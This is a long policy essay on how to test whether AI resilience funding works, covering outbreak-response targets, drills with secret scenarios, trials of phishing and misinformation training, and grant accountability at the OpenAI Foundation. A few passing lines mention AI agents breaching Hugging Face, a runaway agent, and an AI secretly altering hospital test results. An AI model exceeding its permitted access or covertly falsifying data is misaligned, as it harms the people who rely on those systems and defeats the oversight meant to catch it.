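Studies of the target so far are observational, so they show how countries perform against it, not whether adopting it saves lives. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) assessed 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Within the time limits, countries detected 54% of the events, gave notice of 71%, and completed the early actions for 49%. Only 27% of events met all three limits. The countries chose which events to include, partly by whether they had the data, so 27% is not an estimate of how they usually perform.

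If the three steps had been independent, we would expect about 19% of events to meet every limit (0.54 × 0.71 × 0.49). The actual share was higher because events that met one limit tended to meet the others. An average across all events would hide differences between diseases. Six of the eleven outbreaks of viral hemorrhagic fever met the whole target, but none of the ten outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases did.

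The explanations for the delays may be more useful than the scores. Most obstacles to detection were in clinics and communities, and the most common was that health workers didn't suspect or recognize the disease. A country that responded to its low score by building a national operations center would not have addressed these obstacles.

Thailand applied the target much more widely. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) covered 1,435 events from January 2024 to June 2025, half of which met all three limits. The researchers could time an event only if officials had recorded its key dates, so the results may omit some badly managed outbreaks with poor records. None of the events in hotels met the full target. Notification was timely for 95% of events involving the most dangerous diseases, which Thai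 law requires officials to report within three hours, compared with 73% of events overall. The law may have helped, but officials would probably report a disease such as Ebola quickly without it.

Countries can also improve their scores by not looking for outbreaks, because an outbreak that nobody notices never enters the data. A country that starts searching harder may discover several that began months earlier, which would make its detection times look worse even though its surveillance had improved. Outside checks on the start dates would help, as would a separate count of outbreaks that other countries noticed first.

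By August 2026 about half the world's countries had adopted the target or were moving toward it, according to the 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7‑1‑7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026). The Alliance promotes the target but acknowledges in its summary of 1,680 outbreaks that no health system meets it every time. Frieden credits faster systems for the drop in deaths between Uganda's Ebola outbreaks, from 55 in 2022 to four in 2025. Speed may well have helped, but two outbreaks are too few to show it, and by the second one Uganda also had doses of an experimental vaccine in the country.

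Funders have started to use the target, though not always to measure performance. Watakulsin and colleagues note that meeting it is now a goal in the World Health Organization's work program. The Pandemic Fund, which finances preparedness in poorer countries, counts how many countries have applied the approach. The Fund's indicator measures activity rather than speed, since a country could apply 7-1-7 to every outbreak, miss every time limit and still be counted.

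AI resilience programs could keep similar dates for ordinary cyberattacks. The hospital network would record when a criminal got in, when its staff noticed, when they told the authorities and when they contained the attack. This is only possible for harms that happen often enough, which excludes the ones that general resilience spending is mainly meant to cover.

### What one exercise can show

For rare events, the obvious alternative is an exercise, but critics can object that a drill tests only the scenario someone wrote. If the hospital network practices its response to stolen passwords every spring, it will get good at responding to stolen passwords, but not necessarily to other attacks.

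*Preparedness Exercises 2.0* (Jackson and McKay, 2011) compares exercises to engineering tests, in which the design of the test determines what anyone can learn from it.

| Exercise | What it can reveal | What it can't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discussion around a table | Gaps in plans and confusion over who decides | Breakdowns that happen only when people and vehicles move |
| Realistic full-scale exercise | Which failures occur and what they cost | How often they occur, unless someone pays to repeat it |
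| Deliberate overload | Which parts break first | How likely they are to break in a smaller emergency |
| Forced failure, such as "the phones are down" | Whether staff can work around it | How likely the failure is |
| Drill of a single function | How well that function works | Problems in its connections to the rest of the system |

AI incident exercises have relied heavily on the first kind. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held two tabletop exercises with AI companies and other agencies in 2024, and drew on them for a guide to sharing information about AI incidents, published in January 2025. RAND has also run games in which participants play senior US officials during an AI crisis. These exercises are a sensible start, because nobody can time a response until the people involved know whom to call. But measuring how long it would take to shut down a runaway AI agent or restore the systems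 it damaged requires practicing those tasks, not just discussing them.

Even a realistic exercise is only one observation. A response with a 60% chance of full performance will pass three drills in a row 22% of the time. To be 95% confident that reliability is above 90%, an evaluator would need 29 passes without a failure. No city could afford 29 full-scale exercises, but the hospital network could restore 29 backups in about seven months.

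Jackson and McKay suggest combining results from many exercises and real emergencies, linking them by failure mode. Suppose the hazardous materials team does badly in a chemical weapons exercise. If the problem was that the team's instructions never arrived, planners could learn as much about it from a hurricane exercise as from another chemical one. A communications failure that turns up in both kinds of exercise is better evidence of a general weakness than either result alone.

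This answers part of the objection, because different scenarios share failure modes. But it doesn't settle whether practice on one scenario improves performance on others, and that improvement is what funders of general resilience are paying for.

### Scenarios the program hasn't seen

An evaluator could test that directly with scenarios kept secret from the program. Jackson and McKay don't propose this, but it is a natural extension of their comparison with engineering tests. Teachers likewise put new questions on an exam because a student who has seen the questions may have learned only the answers.

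An outside group would first write a large collection of scenarios with different causes, times of day, staff absences and equipment damage. Participants could see some of them and practice as much as they liked. The outside group would keep the rest secret, draw a few at random before the program began and a few more afterward, and measure recovery each time. It would have to retire each scenario after use, because participants could describe it to others.

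Suppose the hospital network takes nine days to restore normal care in both kinds of scenario before the program. Afterward it takes two days in the attack it rehearsed and an average of four in the undisclosed scenarios. Then

carry-over = improvement on undisclosed scenarios / improvement on the rehearsed one = (9 − 4) / (9 − 2) = 71%

If recovery in the undisclosed scenarios still took nine days, the carry-over would be zero, and the network would have paid to prepare for only one scenario. That preparation may be worth having, but the network shouldn't describe it as general resilience.

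A handful of scenarios is enough to detect a large effect but not a small one. If recovery times have a standard deviation of about three days across scenarios, and the evaluators use eight undisclosed scenarios before the program and eight after, the standard error of the difference is √(9/8 + 9/8) = 1.5 days. An improvement of five days would be unlikely to be chance, but an improvement of one day easily could be. Comparing the results with those of hospitals outside the program would help rule out other explanations, such as better software that every hospital received.

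Nobody should shut off a working hospital's records without warning, so the tests would have to use a copy of the system or a single department with paper backups ready. The people who write the secret scenarios also shouldn't sell training to the hospitals they test. The simulated attacks under DORA show that large organizations can keep a test secret from the people who have to respond to it, even when it runs for months on live systems.

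### How far this reaches toward unnamed threats

Even a scenario that is new to the hospital was imagined by someone. Strictly, good results on a random sample of scenarios support conclusions only about the collection the sample came from, which doesn't include threats that none of its writers thought of.

Evaluators can learn somewhat more by leaving whole categories of scenario out of practice. The network might practice only for cyberattacks, then be tested on a burst pipe, a strike or a supplier's bankruptcy. If its performance falls only a little as the scenarios become less familiar, there is some reason to expect it to cope with the next unfamiliar problem. If its performance collapses as soon as the problem isn't a cyberattack, it is very hard to believe that the network is ready for unknown threats. The test is therefore better at exposing false claims of generality than at confirming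 true ones.

Testing how well an organization copes with a loss, whatever its cause, also helps. Countless things might disable a hospital, but the list of what it can lose is fairly short, including power, records, phones, staff, supplies and the building itself. A forced-failure exercise can remove any of these without specifying the cause. A nurse who can give the right drugs without a computer can do so whether the outage comes from a criminal, an AI agent or a flood. For harms that consist of lost services, this is the strongest reply to the claim that nobody can test preparation for unnamed threats.

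A recovery drill works less well when the cause of the failure changes the response. After a flood, engineers should restore the records as fast as possible, but after an attack they must first make sure the intruder is gone. An AI system that quietly altered test results for weeks would be worse still, because nobody would know there was anything to restore. The number of hospitals affected also matters, because the same few engineers serve all twelve.

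Unexpected incidents provide an occasional check on drills and recovery tests. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals. Few hospitals had rehearsed an outage caused by their own security software. A hospital network with good drill records could have compared them with its recovery that week to learn whether its practice carried over to an event that no evaluator had designed. Harms that build up gradually, such as a loss of trust in what people see online, don't allow even this occasional check, because there is no moment of failure from which to time the recovery.

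## Testing single measures with trials and cost-benefit studies

Evaluators can also split a broad program into separate measures and test them one at a time. The hospital network can't run an experiment on catastrophes, but its staff get fraudulent emails every week. It could train a randomly chosen half of the staff and count how often each half falls for these emails. The untrained half would provide the counterfactual.

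Researchers have run trials on three kinds of training that would fit into most plans for AI resilience: recognizing fraudulent emails, resisting manipulation, and spotting AI-generated images. All three are forms of education, which Bengio and colleagues also list as a specific defense against AI-generated content.

### Phishing training

A phishing email tries to trick its reader into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. AI makes convincing ones easier to write, so training staff to recognize them is an obvious use of resilience money. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a trial in which 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, were sent simulated phishing emails about once a month for eight months in 2023.

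The hospital system had randomly divided the staff into five groups of roughly 3,950. In four of the groups, anyone who clicked the link landed on a training page, which was either static or interactive, and either generic or tailored to that email. In the control group, clicking led to an error message. On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, but the results varied from email to email. These are six of the ten:

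| Subject of the email | Control group clicked | Trained groups clicked (average) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

The choice of email affected the click rate far more than the training did. If an employer with no control group sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June, it would see the click rate fall from 31% to 2% and could easily credit its training for the drop.

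Even the 1.7-point drop in click rate overstates the training's protection against a criminal who needs only one click. The control group's average click rate across the ten emails was 13.8%. If a criminal sends such an email to 20 employees who decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 95% without the training (1 − 0.862^20) and 92% with it.

The effect was small partly because few people read the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. In a typical round, about 90% of employees didn't click and so saw no training. Employees who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click later than those who started one and gave up. They may have been more careful people to begin with, but finishing a static page brought no such benefit, which counts somewhat against that explanation. The trial is therefore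 strong evidence against delivering training this way, but weaker evidence about how much a lesson can help someone who pays attention.

Two other workplace studies found little or no benefit. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that this kind of training didn't help and could even make people more susceptible. In a smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), training helped a little, but Ho and colleagues point out that it helped no more than an email warning staff about the consequences of failing the next test.

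Most employers have only their own click records, which are hard to interpret. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analyzed 17 rounds of simulated phishing at a university with 19,341 employees. Someone who had clicked on one email had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9% for someone who hadn't. Much of that gap existed because some people are always more likely to click, but Hydari and colleagues estimate that the click and the training page after it raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked saw a training page, so we can't tell from the records whether people would have done better or worse without one.

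### Prebunking and media literacy

Prebunking tries to make people harder to manipulate by showing them a weakened example of a trick, such as a false choice between two options, before they meet the real thing. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) reports that in an earlier field experiment on YouTube, the most effective of several short videos had an effect size of 0.13. That is about the same as raising the share of correct answers from 50% to 56%.

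It is harder to find out whether people then behave differently. For *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (2025), Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues ran ads on Twitter (now X) aimed at a list of 967,640 users. One group was meant to get a 30-second video about emotional manipulation, and the other a video about how children learn. In the first of two studies, both groups then linked to unreliable sources in about 0.47% of their posts with links. The second study found no improvement either.

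These null results are weak evidence about the video's effect, because Roozenbeek and colleagues estimate that only about 7.5% of the targeted users saw it. If the video reduced some behavior by 10% among viewers, the reduction across the whole group would be 0.75%. Detecting an effect that diluted takes about (1/0.075)² ≈ 178 times as many people as a trial in which everyone watches. The data could also have produced a false success, because the researchers found statistically significant effects in opposite directions depending on whether they compared hours or days around the start of the ads.

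The most encouraging recent result comes from Bihar, one of India's poorest states. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of a course on health misinformation, run with a state agency and involving 13,500 students in 583 villages. Students in some villages had four 90-minute classes over 14 weeks, while students in the control villages studied conversational English. At the end, those who had taken the misinformation course were 0.32 standard deviations better at telling true claims from false ones, enough to move an average student to about the 63rd percentile. Four months later, the advantage was still 0.26 standard deviations among 2,059 students.

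At that point the researchers also asked about political news, which the course had not covered, and found an advantage of 0.31. This is the best evidence from any of these trials that training in one subject can help with another. Testing a hospital with undisclosed scenarios would measure the same kind of carry-over. But the students were answering survey questions, and the course had no overall effect on what they did to counter misinformation.

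The course may have worked partly because it was longer. Badrinathan's *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* tested a one-hour, in-person training program in a trial with 1,224 people during India's 2019 elections. Amar and colleagues report that this program had no effect. The two trials also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The effects of shorter treatments tend to fade. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* reports five experiments with 11,759 people, in which the effects of text and video could last a month, while those of games faded sooner. Reminders strengthened effects that were fading. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, reports that effects last a week or more, and three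 months or more with reminders. Correcting a particular belief doesn't seem to build a lasting skill. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people who talked with an AI believed fewer falsehoods but became no better at judging new claims over time.

Training of this kind can also make people distrust everything. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes a trial, begun with 851 Americans, in which the training avoided this. The trial ran for two days, which is too short to measure how long the benefit lasts. Dropout was 15% in the two groups that learned about manipulation strategies and 8% in the others, which could make the training look more effective than it was if the people who quit were less attentive.

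### Spotting AI-generated images

Distrust is a bigger problem when people learn to spot fake images, because someone who calls every image fake will catch every fake. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) tested five short lessons on 1,200 Americans. The best one explained common errors in AI-generated images, such as merged fingers and impossible reflections, with a picture of each. People who took it recognized 74% of the fakes, compared with 61% in the control group. The same advice without pictures raised the figure to 69%, and the other three lessons made no significant difference.

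After two weeks, none of the lessons had a statistically significant effect. The researchers then registered a plan and repeated the experiment with 600 new people. This time, people who had taken the illustrated lesson still did better after two weeks, recognizing 78% of fakes compared with 69% in the control group.

Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons didn't make people more skeptical of real photos, but the evidence for this is weak. In the first experiment, people who took the illustrated lesson recognized 80% of real photos as real, compared with 84% in the control group. The difference could have been chance, but the data were also consistent with a drop of up to nine percentage points. In the repeat experiment, a game-based lesson reduced recognition of real photos from 83% to 75%.

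A small loss of accuracy on real photos matters because most photos are real. Two-thirds of the test images were fake, but suppose a person sees only 50 fakes in every 1,000 images. At the rates from the first experiment, the illustrated lesson would help her catch 37 fakes instead of 31, but she would also reject 190 real photos instead of 152, so she would make more errors overall.

Other trials had mixed results on real images. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, a trial of 184 participants, a short training session raised overall accuracy by 2.8 points compared with the control group but made people worse at recognizing real faces. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated* (2026) reports that half an hour reviewing seven real and 50 AI-generated images with an expert improved analysts' judgment of both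 kinds. The study tested them just before and after the session, so it doesn't show whether the improvement lasts.

Training people to spot fake faces from one particular image generator seems to have fewer side effects than general-purpose training. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), training improved the detection of fake faces in nine of ten conditions. General-purpose training made people worse at recognizing real faces in the tests for some generators, while generator-specific training did not. However, generator-specific training may stop helping when a new generator comes out.

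### Six dollars saved per dollar spent

Trials work less well for measures like stronger buildings, whose benefits arrive over decades, so economists use cost-benefit analysis for these. The best-known example comes from the National Institute of Building Sciences, a nonprofit chartered by the US Congress. According to PreventionWeb's *Natural hazard mitigation saves* (2019), the institute found that every $1 spent saves $6 when it goes to federal mitigation grants and $11 when it goes to adopting model building codes. Mitigation grants pay for work such as raising houses above flood level. They are separate from the preparedness grants that GAO criticized, although FEMA manages programs of both kinds.

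The calculation is

benefit-cost ratio = present value of the losses avoided / cost of the measure

Suppose it costs $100,000 to raise a house above most floods. Each year there is a 4% chance of a moderate flood that would do $100,000 of damage and a 1% chance of a severe one that would do $300,000. Raising the house prevents all of the moderate damage and $250,000 of the severe damage, so the expected saving is 0.04 × $100,000 + 0.01 × $250,000 = $6,500 a year. Over 50 years, with future savings discounted at 3% a year, that is worth about $167,000 today, a benefit-cost ratio of 1.7. At a discount rate of 7%, the ratio falls to 0.9, so the work costs more than it is expected to save.

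For real houses, engineers can estimate most of these numbers. River gauges and flood maps show how often water reaches a given height, and seismic records do the same for shaking. Insurance claims and damage surveys show how much damage floods and earthquakes do to each type of building. Analysts usually also put a value on lost business, injuries and deaths.

The $6 is therefore mainly a model's forecast, like the estimate of lives saved in Nepal's schools, and the savings haven't been counted. It is also an average, so the next dollar may save less if the most exposed buildings are already protected. Healy and Malhotra estimated $15 by comparing counties, which shows how much the answer depends on the method and on what counts as preparedness.

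For the hospital network, a similar calculation depends almost entirely on the yearly chance of an attack at each hospital, which was 5% in the first example. If the chance is p and everything else stays the same, the ratio over five years (without discounting) is

(p × 7 × $500,000 × 12 × 5) / $6 million = 35p

An attack rate of 1% gives a ratio of 0.35, 5% gives 1.75, and 20% gives 7. Data on past ransomware attacks narrow the range somewhat, but a new kind of AI harm may have no past events to draw on. Bengio and colleagues report that systematic data on how common and severe AI harms are remain limited for most risks. Analysts also have no damage curves for AI like those for floods and earthquakes.

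The formula is still useful for finding the break-even point. The network's program pays for itself if the yearly attack rate is above 1/35, or about 2.9%, which gives critics a specific number to dispute.

### From tested parts to an untested whole

A program may achieve more or less than the sum of its measures' trial results, even if every measure has passed a trial. In the simplest case, the effects fade. If a video helps for a month and staff watch it once a year, it protects them for one month a year.

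Measures can also overlap. If an email filter and a training course each stop half of all phishing attacks, together they stop 75% if their successes are independent, but only 50% if they stop the same attacks. Some overlap seems likely, since crude emails are easy for both software and people to recognize.

Other measures reinforce each other. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports of suspicious emails could quickly reveal a new phishing campaign. Like SecureBio's early warning, a report is useful only if somebody acts on it. Evaluators can test how much two such measures reinforce each other by randomly giving departments neither measure, one of them, or both. Suppose departments with neither have ten break-ins a year, those with training in reporting have nine, those with a response team have eight, and those with both have four. Together the measures prevent six break-ins,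 twice the total of their separate effects. But ten measures have 1,024 possible combinations, so evaluators can test only the few that seem most likely to interact.

Results may also change as a program grows. The Bihar students' parents also became better at judging claims, so a trial that tested only the students would have missed part of the benefit. Other extrapolations rest on weaker evidence. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* puts the small effect from YouTube into a model of Twitter. It assumes that the effect carries over, lasts a full month and reduces sharing in proportion to belief. But earlier research on the video that Roozenbeek and colleagues used found that its effect decayed within 48 hours.

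A program can also consist entirely of effective measures without being general. The three kinds of training here all teach individuals to notice deception, so a funder could pay for all of them, show that each works, and still do nothing for a hospital whose backups fail. Trials can show that the money for each measure was well spent, but checking whether the program is general requires something like the undisclosed scenarios.

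### What gets tested

Researchers have tested these kinds of training so often partly because they can easily assign individuals to them at random. A country has only one national team for coordinating its response to a cyberattack, so researchers can't test it the same way. A funder who insists on trial evidence will tend to pay for courses and neglect the team, much as the emergency manager neglected drills when the state rewarded purchases.

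The choice of what to count can cause the same problem within a single measure. If Lain and colleagues had recorded only clicks, they would have missed the employees' most useful action, warning the security team. The San Diego trial didn't cover reporting because staff there could report in several ways.

Untested measures can also be overrated. Many of these trials found small effects, and a response team may look impressive by comparison only because no one has run a trial that could show it doesn't work. The lack of a trial is a reason to look for other evidence, such as recovery tests.

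### Do failures on common harms predict failures on rare ones?

People who favor testing can reply that a measure that fails against common harms is less likely to work against rare ones. Suppose half of all measures would work in a rare disaster, and that 80% of those also work against common harms, compared with 40% of the rest. If a measure then fails against common harms, the chance that it would work in the disaster falls from 50% to (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 25%. If performance against common harms were unrelated to performance in disasters, that chance would stay at 50%.

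So the reply depends on whether the measure works the same way in both cases. For phishing training it largely does, because a rare, devastating attack can start with the same kind of email as a routine one. Training that barely reduces clicks on a fake vacation policy seems unlikely to stop a message that an AI has tailored to one employee. Success on an easy test is less informative, because it may not carry over to harder attacks. Training cut clicks on the login email by two-thirds, but on the dress code email by only a tenth. The pattern isn't consistent, since training didn't help with the equally simple password email. Ho and colleagues suggest that password managers may be a better investment. A password manager that fills in a password only on the correct site doesn't depend on how persuasive the email is.

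The reply is much weaker for measures that matter only in large events. A trial that counted ten-minute computer outages would probably find no benefit from offline backups, because staff can wait for the system to come back. That result would be almost no evidence of how much backups help in an attack that locks the records for nine days. If hardly anyone received a measure, as with the Twitter ads, a null result also doesn't show that the measure failed.

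Supporters of general spending can't use this exception often, though. If they fund a public awareness course because it should help against many threats, including ones nobody has named, they are assuming that people will use the same skills against common and rare harms. If the course doesn't help with ordinary scams, they need to explain why it would work any better against an unfamiliar one.

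## Funding rules that would make resilience accountable

A test makes little difference if the funder can ignore the result. In their 2026 statement of research priorities, Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and conclude that better methods won't be enough unless AI developers also face stronger incentives and accountability. Resilience funders need these too, because they could otherwise pay for drills and trials for years without letting the results decide where the money goes.

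### Who answers to whom

In 2007 the political scientist Mark Bovens described accountability as a relationship in which one party has to explain and justify its conduct to another, which can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. To tell whether a resilience program is accountable, we therefore need to know who must answer to whom and for what, and what happens if the answer is bad.

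Suppose a foundation pays for the hospital network's $6 million program. Every December, the network's director must show the foundation how long each hospital takes to restore its records, and the foundation withholds the next payment if the times are too long. This arrangement has everything accountability requires. If the director only has to show how she spent the money, she is accountable for the spending but not for how quickly the hospitals recover. If she publishes the recovery times but nobody can withhold payment, the program is transparent but not accountable.

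US states that broke the spending rules for homeland security grants could have their money frozen, but they didn't lose any for being badly prepared.

Foundations are harder to hold accountable than the groups they fund. A hospital network that wastes a grant may not get another, but a foundation has no voters or customers to lose, so an outside body must be able to ask what its grants achieved.

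### Seven rules

The easiest rule to adopt is to write down the causal chain from the money to the harm it should reduce before approving a grant. This prevents grants with purposes as vague as "enhancing" a bomb squad. The US Agency for International Development introduced a one-page version, the logical framework, around 1970, and aid agencies around the world copied it. Applicants learned to fill in the boxes with whatever would win the grant, and some managers stuck to the original plan after circumstances had changed. A funder can reduce the second problem by letting grantees revise the chain, as long as the old version stays public.

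Next, the funder should measure a baseline before it releases any money, which FEMA never fully did. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency, sets baselines and targets for the main indicators in its country programs. The hospital network expects to save $2.1 million a year, so if measuring the baseline delayed the start by two months, it would lose about $350,000. It could avoid most of that loss by measuring how long a trial recovery takes while the lawyers negotiate the contract.

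Funders should also publish each project's recipient, amount, purpose, target and eventual result. Researchers could check climate aid for relabeling only because donors' project descriptions were in a public database. US charities already have to list their larger grants in a yearly tax filing, but the filings come late and give little detail about each grant. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), The New York Times obtained the OpenAI Foundation's filing for 2025 and reported on it in December 2026. On that schedule, a grant made in January 2026 would appear almost two years later. Publication can also help attackers by showing them which hospitals have weak backups. To avoid this, a funder can combine the results of several hospitals or publish them after the weaknesses are fixed.

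An outside reviewer should then read the project files and check that the work matches the label. Britain's aid watchdog did this for the country's climate finance. Such a review costs little compared with the sums involved. However, the watchdog could not change the counting rules it criticized, and the government kept them. Stricter reviewers can also reach very different totals from lenient ones, so the funder and the reviewers should agree on the standard before anyone sees the results.

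Independent testers have a different job, which is to check whether the funded work is effective. Underwriters Laboratories, which Zaremba praises, is one of the best precedents. It has tested electrical equipment since the 1890s. Fire insurers paid for its early work and wanted accurate results because they also covered the losses from fires.

Testers are less reliable when the organization they test chooses and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment that randomly assigned auditors to factories, paid them from a common pool, and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. The auditors became about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then reduced their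 pollution. A group of AI funders could set up a similar pool to pay for drills with undisclosed scenarios.

It would be hard to find money for the pool that has no connection to AI companies. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, is funded by a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of that money depends on two stock market listings. Testers' budgets would then grow with the value of the industry they investigate. This doesn't make their findings wrong, but it is a reason to seek some of the money from other sources, such as insurers or governments.

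A funder can tie money to test results by paying it in stages. Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, tried this in the 2000s by paying countries $20 for each additional child they reported vaccinating. In 2008, Stephen Lim and colleagues compared the reports with household surveys and found that countries had reported almost twice as many additional children as the surveys supported. Staged payments therefore need independent testers, or they will reward overreporting. The first payment also has to cover the equipment, because poor recipients can't buy backups with money that arrives after the backups pass a test.

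The last rule is an expiry date, after which funding stops unless the funder reviews the results and decides to renew it. Without one, grants tend to continue because recipients have come to rely on them. Since 1977, most Texas state agencies have had a date on which they close unless the legislature votes to keep them. Most survive, but only after a review. For resilience work, the main drawback is that skilled people leave when they see the money running out. A funder can limit this by deciding on renewal a year before the expiry date.

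### What the OpenAI Foundation has published

The OpenAI Foundation is the obvious funder to compare with these rules. Its tax filing values its assets at about $167 billion, more than any other US charity's, and shows about $41 million in grants for 2025. Its grantmaking has since sped up. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts the Foundation's approved commitments at $1 billion over the past eight months, with several hundred million dollars paid out. If approving a grant counts as investing the money, the Foundation has met the one-year goal that Taylor set in March.

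The billion is harder to trace. The Foundation announced $100 million for Alzheimer's research in April, and *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026) reports another $250 million for work on AI's economic effects. With $125 million for health data, $50 million for community groups and the $130 million in resilience grants that Zaremba was finalizing in June, the total is about $655 million. Smaller announcements may account for some of the rest.

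For the resilience program, the comparison looks like this:

| Rule | What the Foundation has made public |
| --- | --- |
| Written causal chain | Reasons for choosing four areas, but no steps from particular grants to less harm |
| Baseline | None in Zaremba's strategy |
| Project-level publication | No list of resilience grants on its news page by early November |
| Outside check of content | Outside advisers reviewed applications to the 2025 community fund; nothing similar announced for resilience |
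| Independent testers | Plans to fund tests of AI models, but not of its own grants |
| Staged release | Unknown, since paying part of a commitment is also normal for a grant that lasts several years |
| Expiry date | None in Zaremba's strategy |

Some of this may exist in private. SecureBio's grant has a numerical target, and other grant agreements may contain similar ones. If so, the Foundation could satisfy several of the rules by publishing what it already has.

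Its other programs show that it can publish details. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced the health grants with examples of what the projects will deliver. One project, OpenADMET, will create open datasets on how the body absorbs drugs, then run blinded competitions to see whether AI models can learn to predict absorption. The competitions will test whether the project's outputs, the datasets, are useful. A resilience grant could include a similar test.

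The community fund names its grantees but does not require particular results from them. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) identifies 163 nonprofits that share $50 million in unrestricted grants. In the previous round, a group of youth orchestras in Pittsburgh received $90,000, a tenth of its yearly budget. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) reports that the group proposed to look into two apps, including one that would match a conductor's comments to recordings of the rehearsal. This may be a good grant, but without a required result, nobody could later say that it had failed.

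Leaving such grants unrestricted helps recipients stay free to criticize the funder, which is especially important when the funder is tied to a powerful company. PICO California, a network of community and faith groups, received $450,000 from the fund while it belonged to a coalition that campaigns for more control over the OpenAI Foundation, and it planned to keep campaigning. If it had to satisfy the Foundation every quarter to get its next payment, it might hesitate to do so. Releasing money in stages therefore suits a contract to install backups much better than support for an organization that is supposed to criticize its funder.

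OpenAI, separately from the Foundation, has pledged $1 billion to people who protect essential services, and the same rules would apply to that pledge. Before giving a water utility subsidized access, the company could record how long the utility takes to fix a serious flaw, then publish how much that time has changed after a year. Parliament could hold Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab to the same rules once the lab has dates and targets to meet.

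### Who could enforce the rules on the Foundation

In practice, the Foundation answers to officials in Delaware and in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware and California both set conditions before they let OpenAI restructure in October 2025.

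OpenAI agrees, in a memorandum signed with the California Attorney General (2025), to report publicly on its progress toward its mission at least once a year. Members of a committee of the Foundation's board must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year. The Foundation must also give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission or control. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco.

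These obligations are enforceable, but they mostly protect the Foundation's control of the company and the priority of safety. The memorandum has no clause on how much the Foundation must give away, what it must publish about its grants or what the grants must achieve. The company writes the yearly public report and could leave resilience grants out of it. The Foundation must pay for experts if the attorney general wants help reviewing a change of control, but not for a review of its grants.

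The attorney general could still ask about the grants' baselines and test results without any new law, because OpenAI has agreed to provide timely information about its operations and its progress toward its mission for these meetings. The public might never hear the answers, though, because the memorandum doesn't require anyone to publish them.

Critics doubt that the OpenAI Foundation is independent enough to judge its own work. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reported in January that the Foundation shared all but one board member with the company. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation contrasts this with the 1990s, when California let nonprofit health insurers become businesses. Those deals put the charitable money into new foundations with separate boards. Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the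 drug company of that name and still has an independent board.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen as calling the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "illusory" because it has never imposed its values on the company. The nonprofit's board did fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, but he was back within days, which lends some support to Weissman's point. Future conflicts may go differently because the restructuring conditions give the board's safety committee the power to stop the release of a model.

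The more ordinary danger for resilience grants is a conflict of interest. Suppose a tester finds that hospitals with OpenAI's security tools recover no faster than hospitals without them. A director who sits on the boards of both the Foundation and the company has a reason to want that result kept quiet, and the Foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in the company. The memorandum requires these directors to take yearly training on their duties, taught partly by the company's own compliance chief. Outside testers with a right to publish would be a much better safeguard.

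Delaware also required the Foundation to have, within a year of the restructuring, at least two directors who don't sit on the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he argues that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results." He was writing about safety at AI companies, but it would be strange to hold the charity that controls one to a lower standard.

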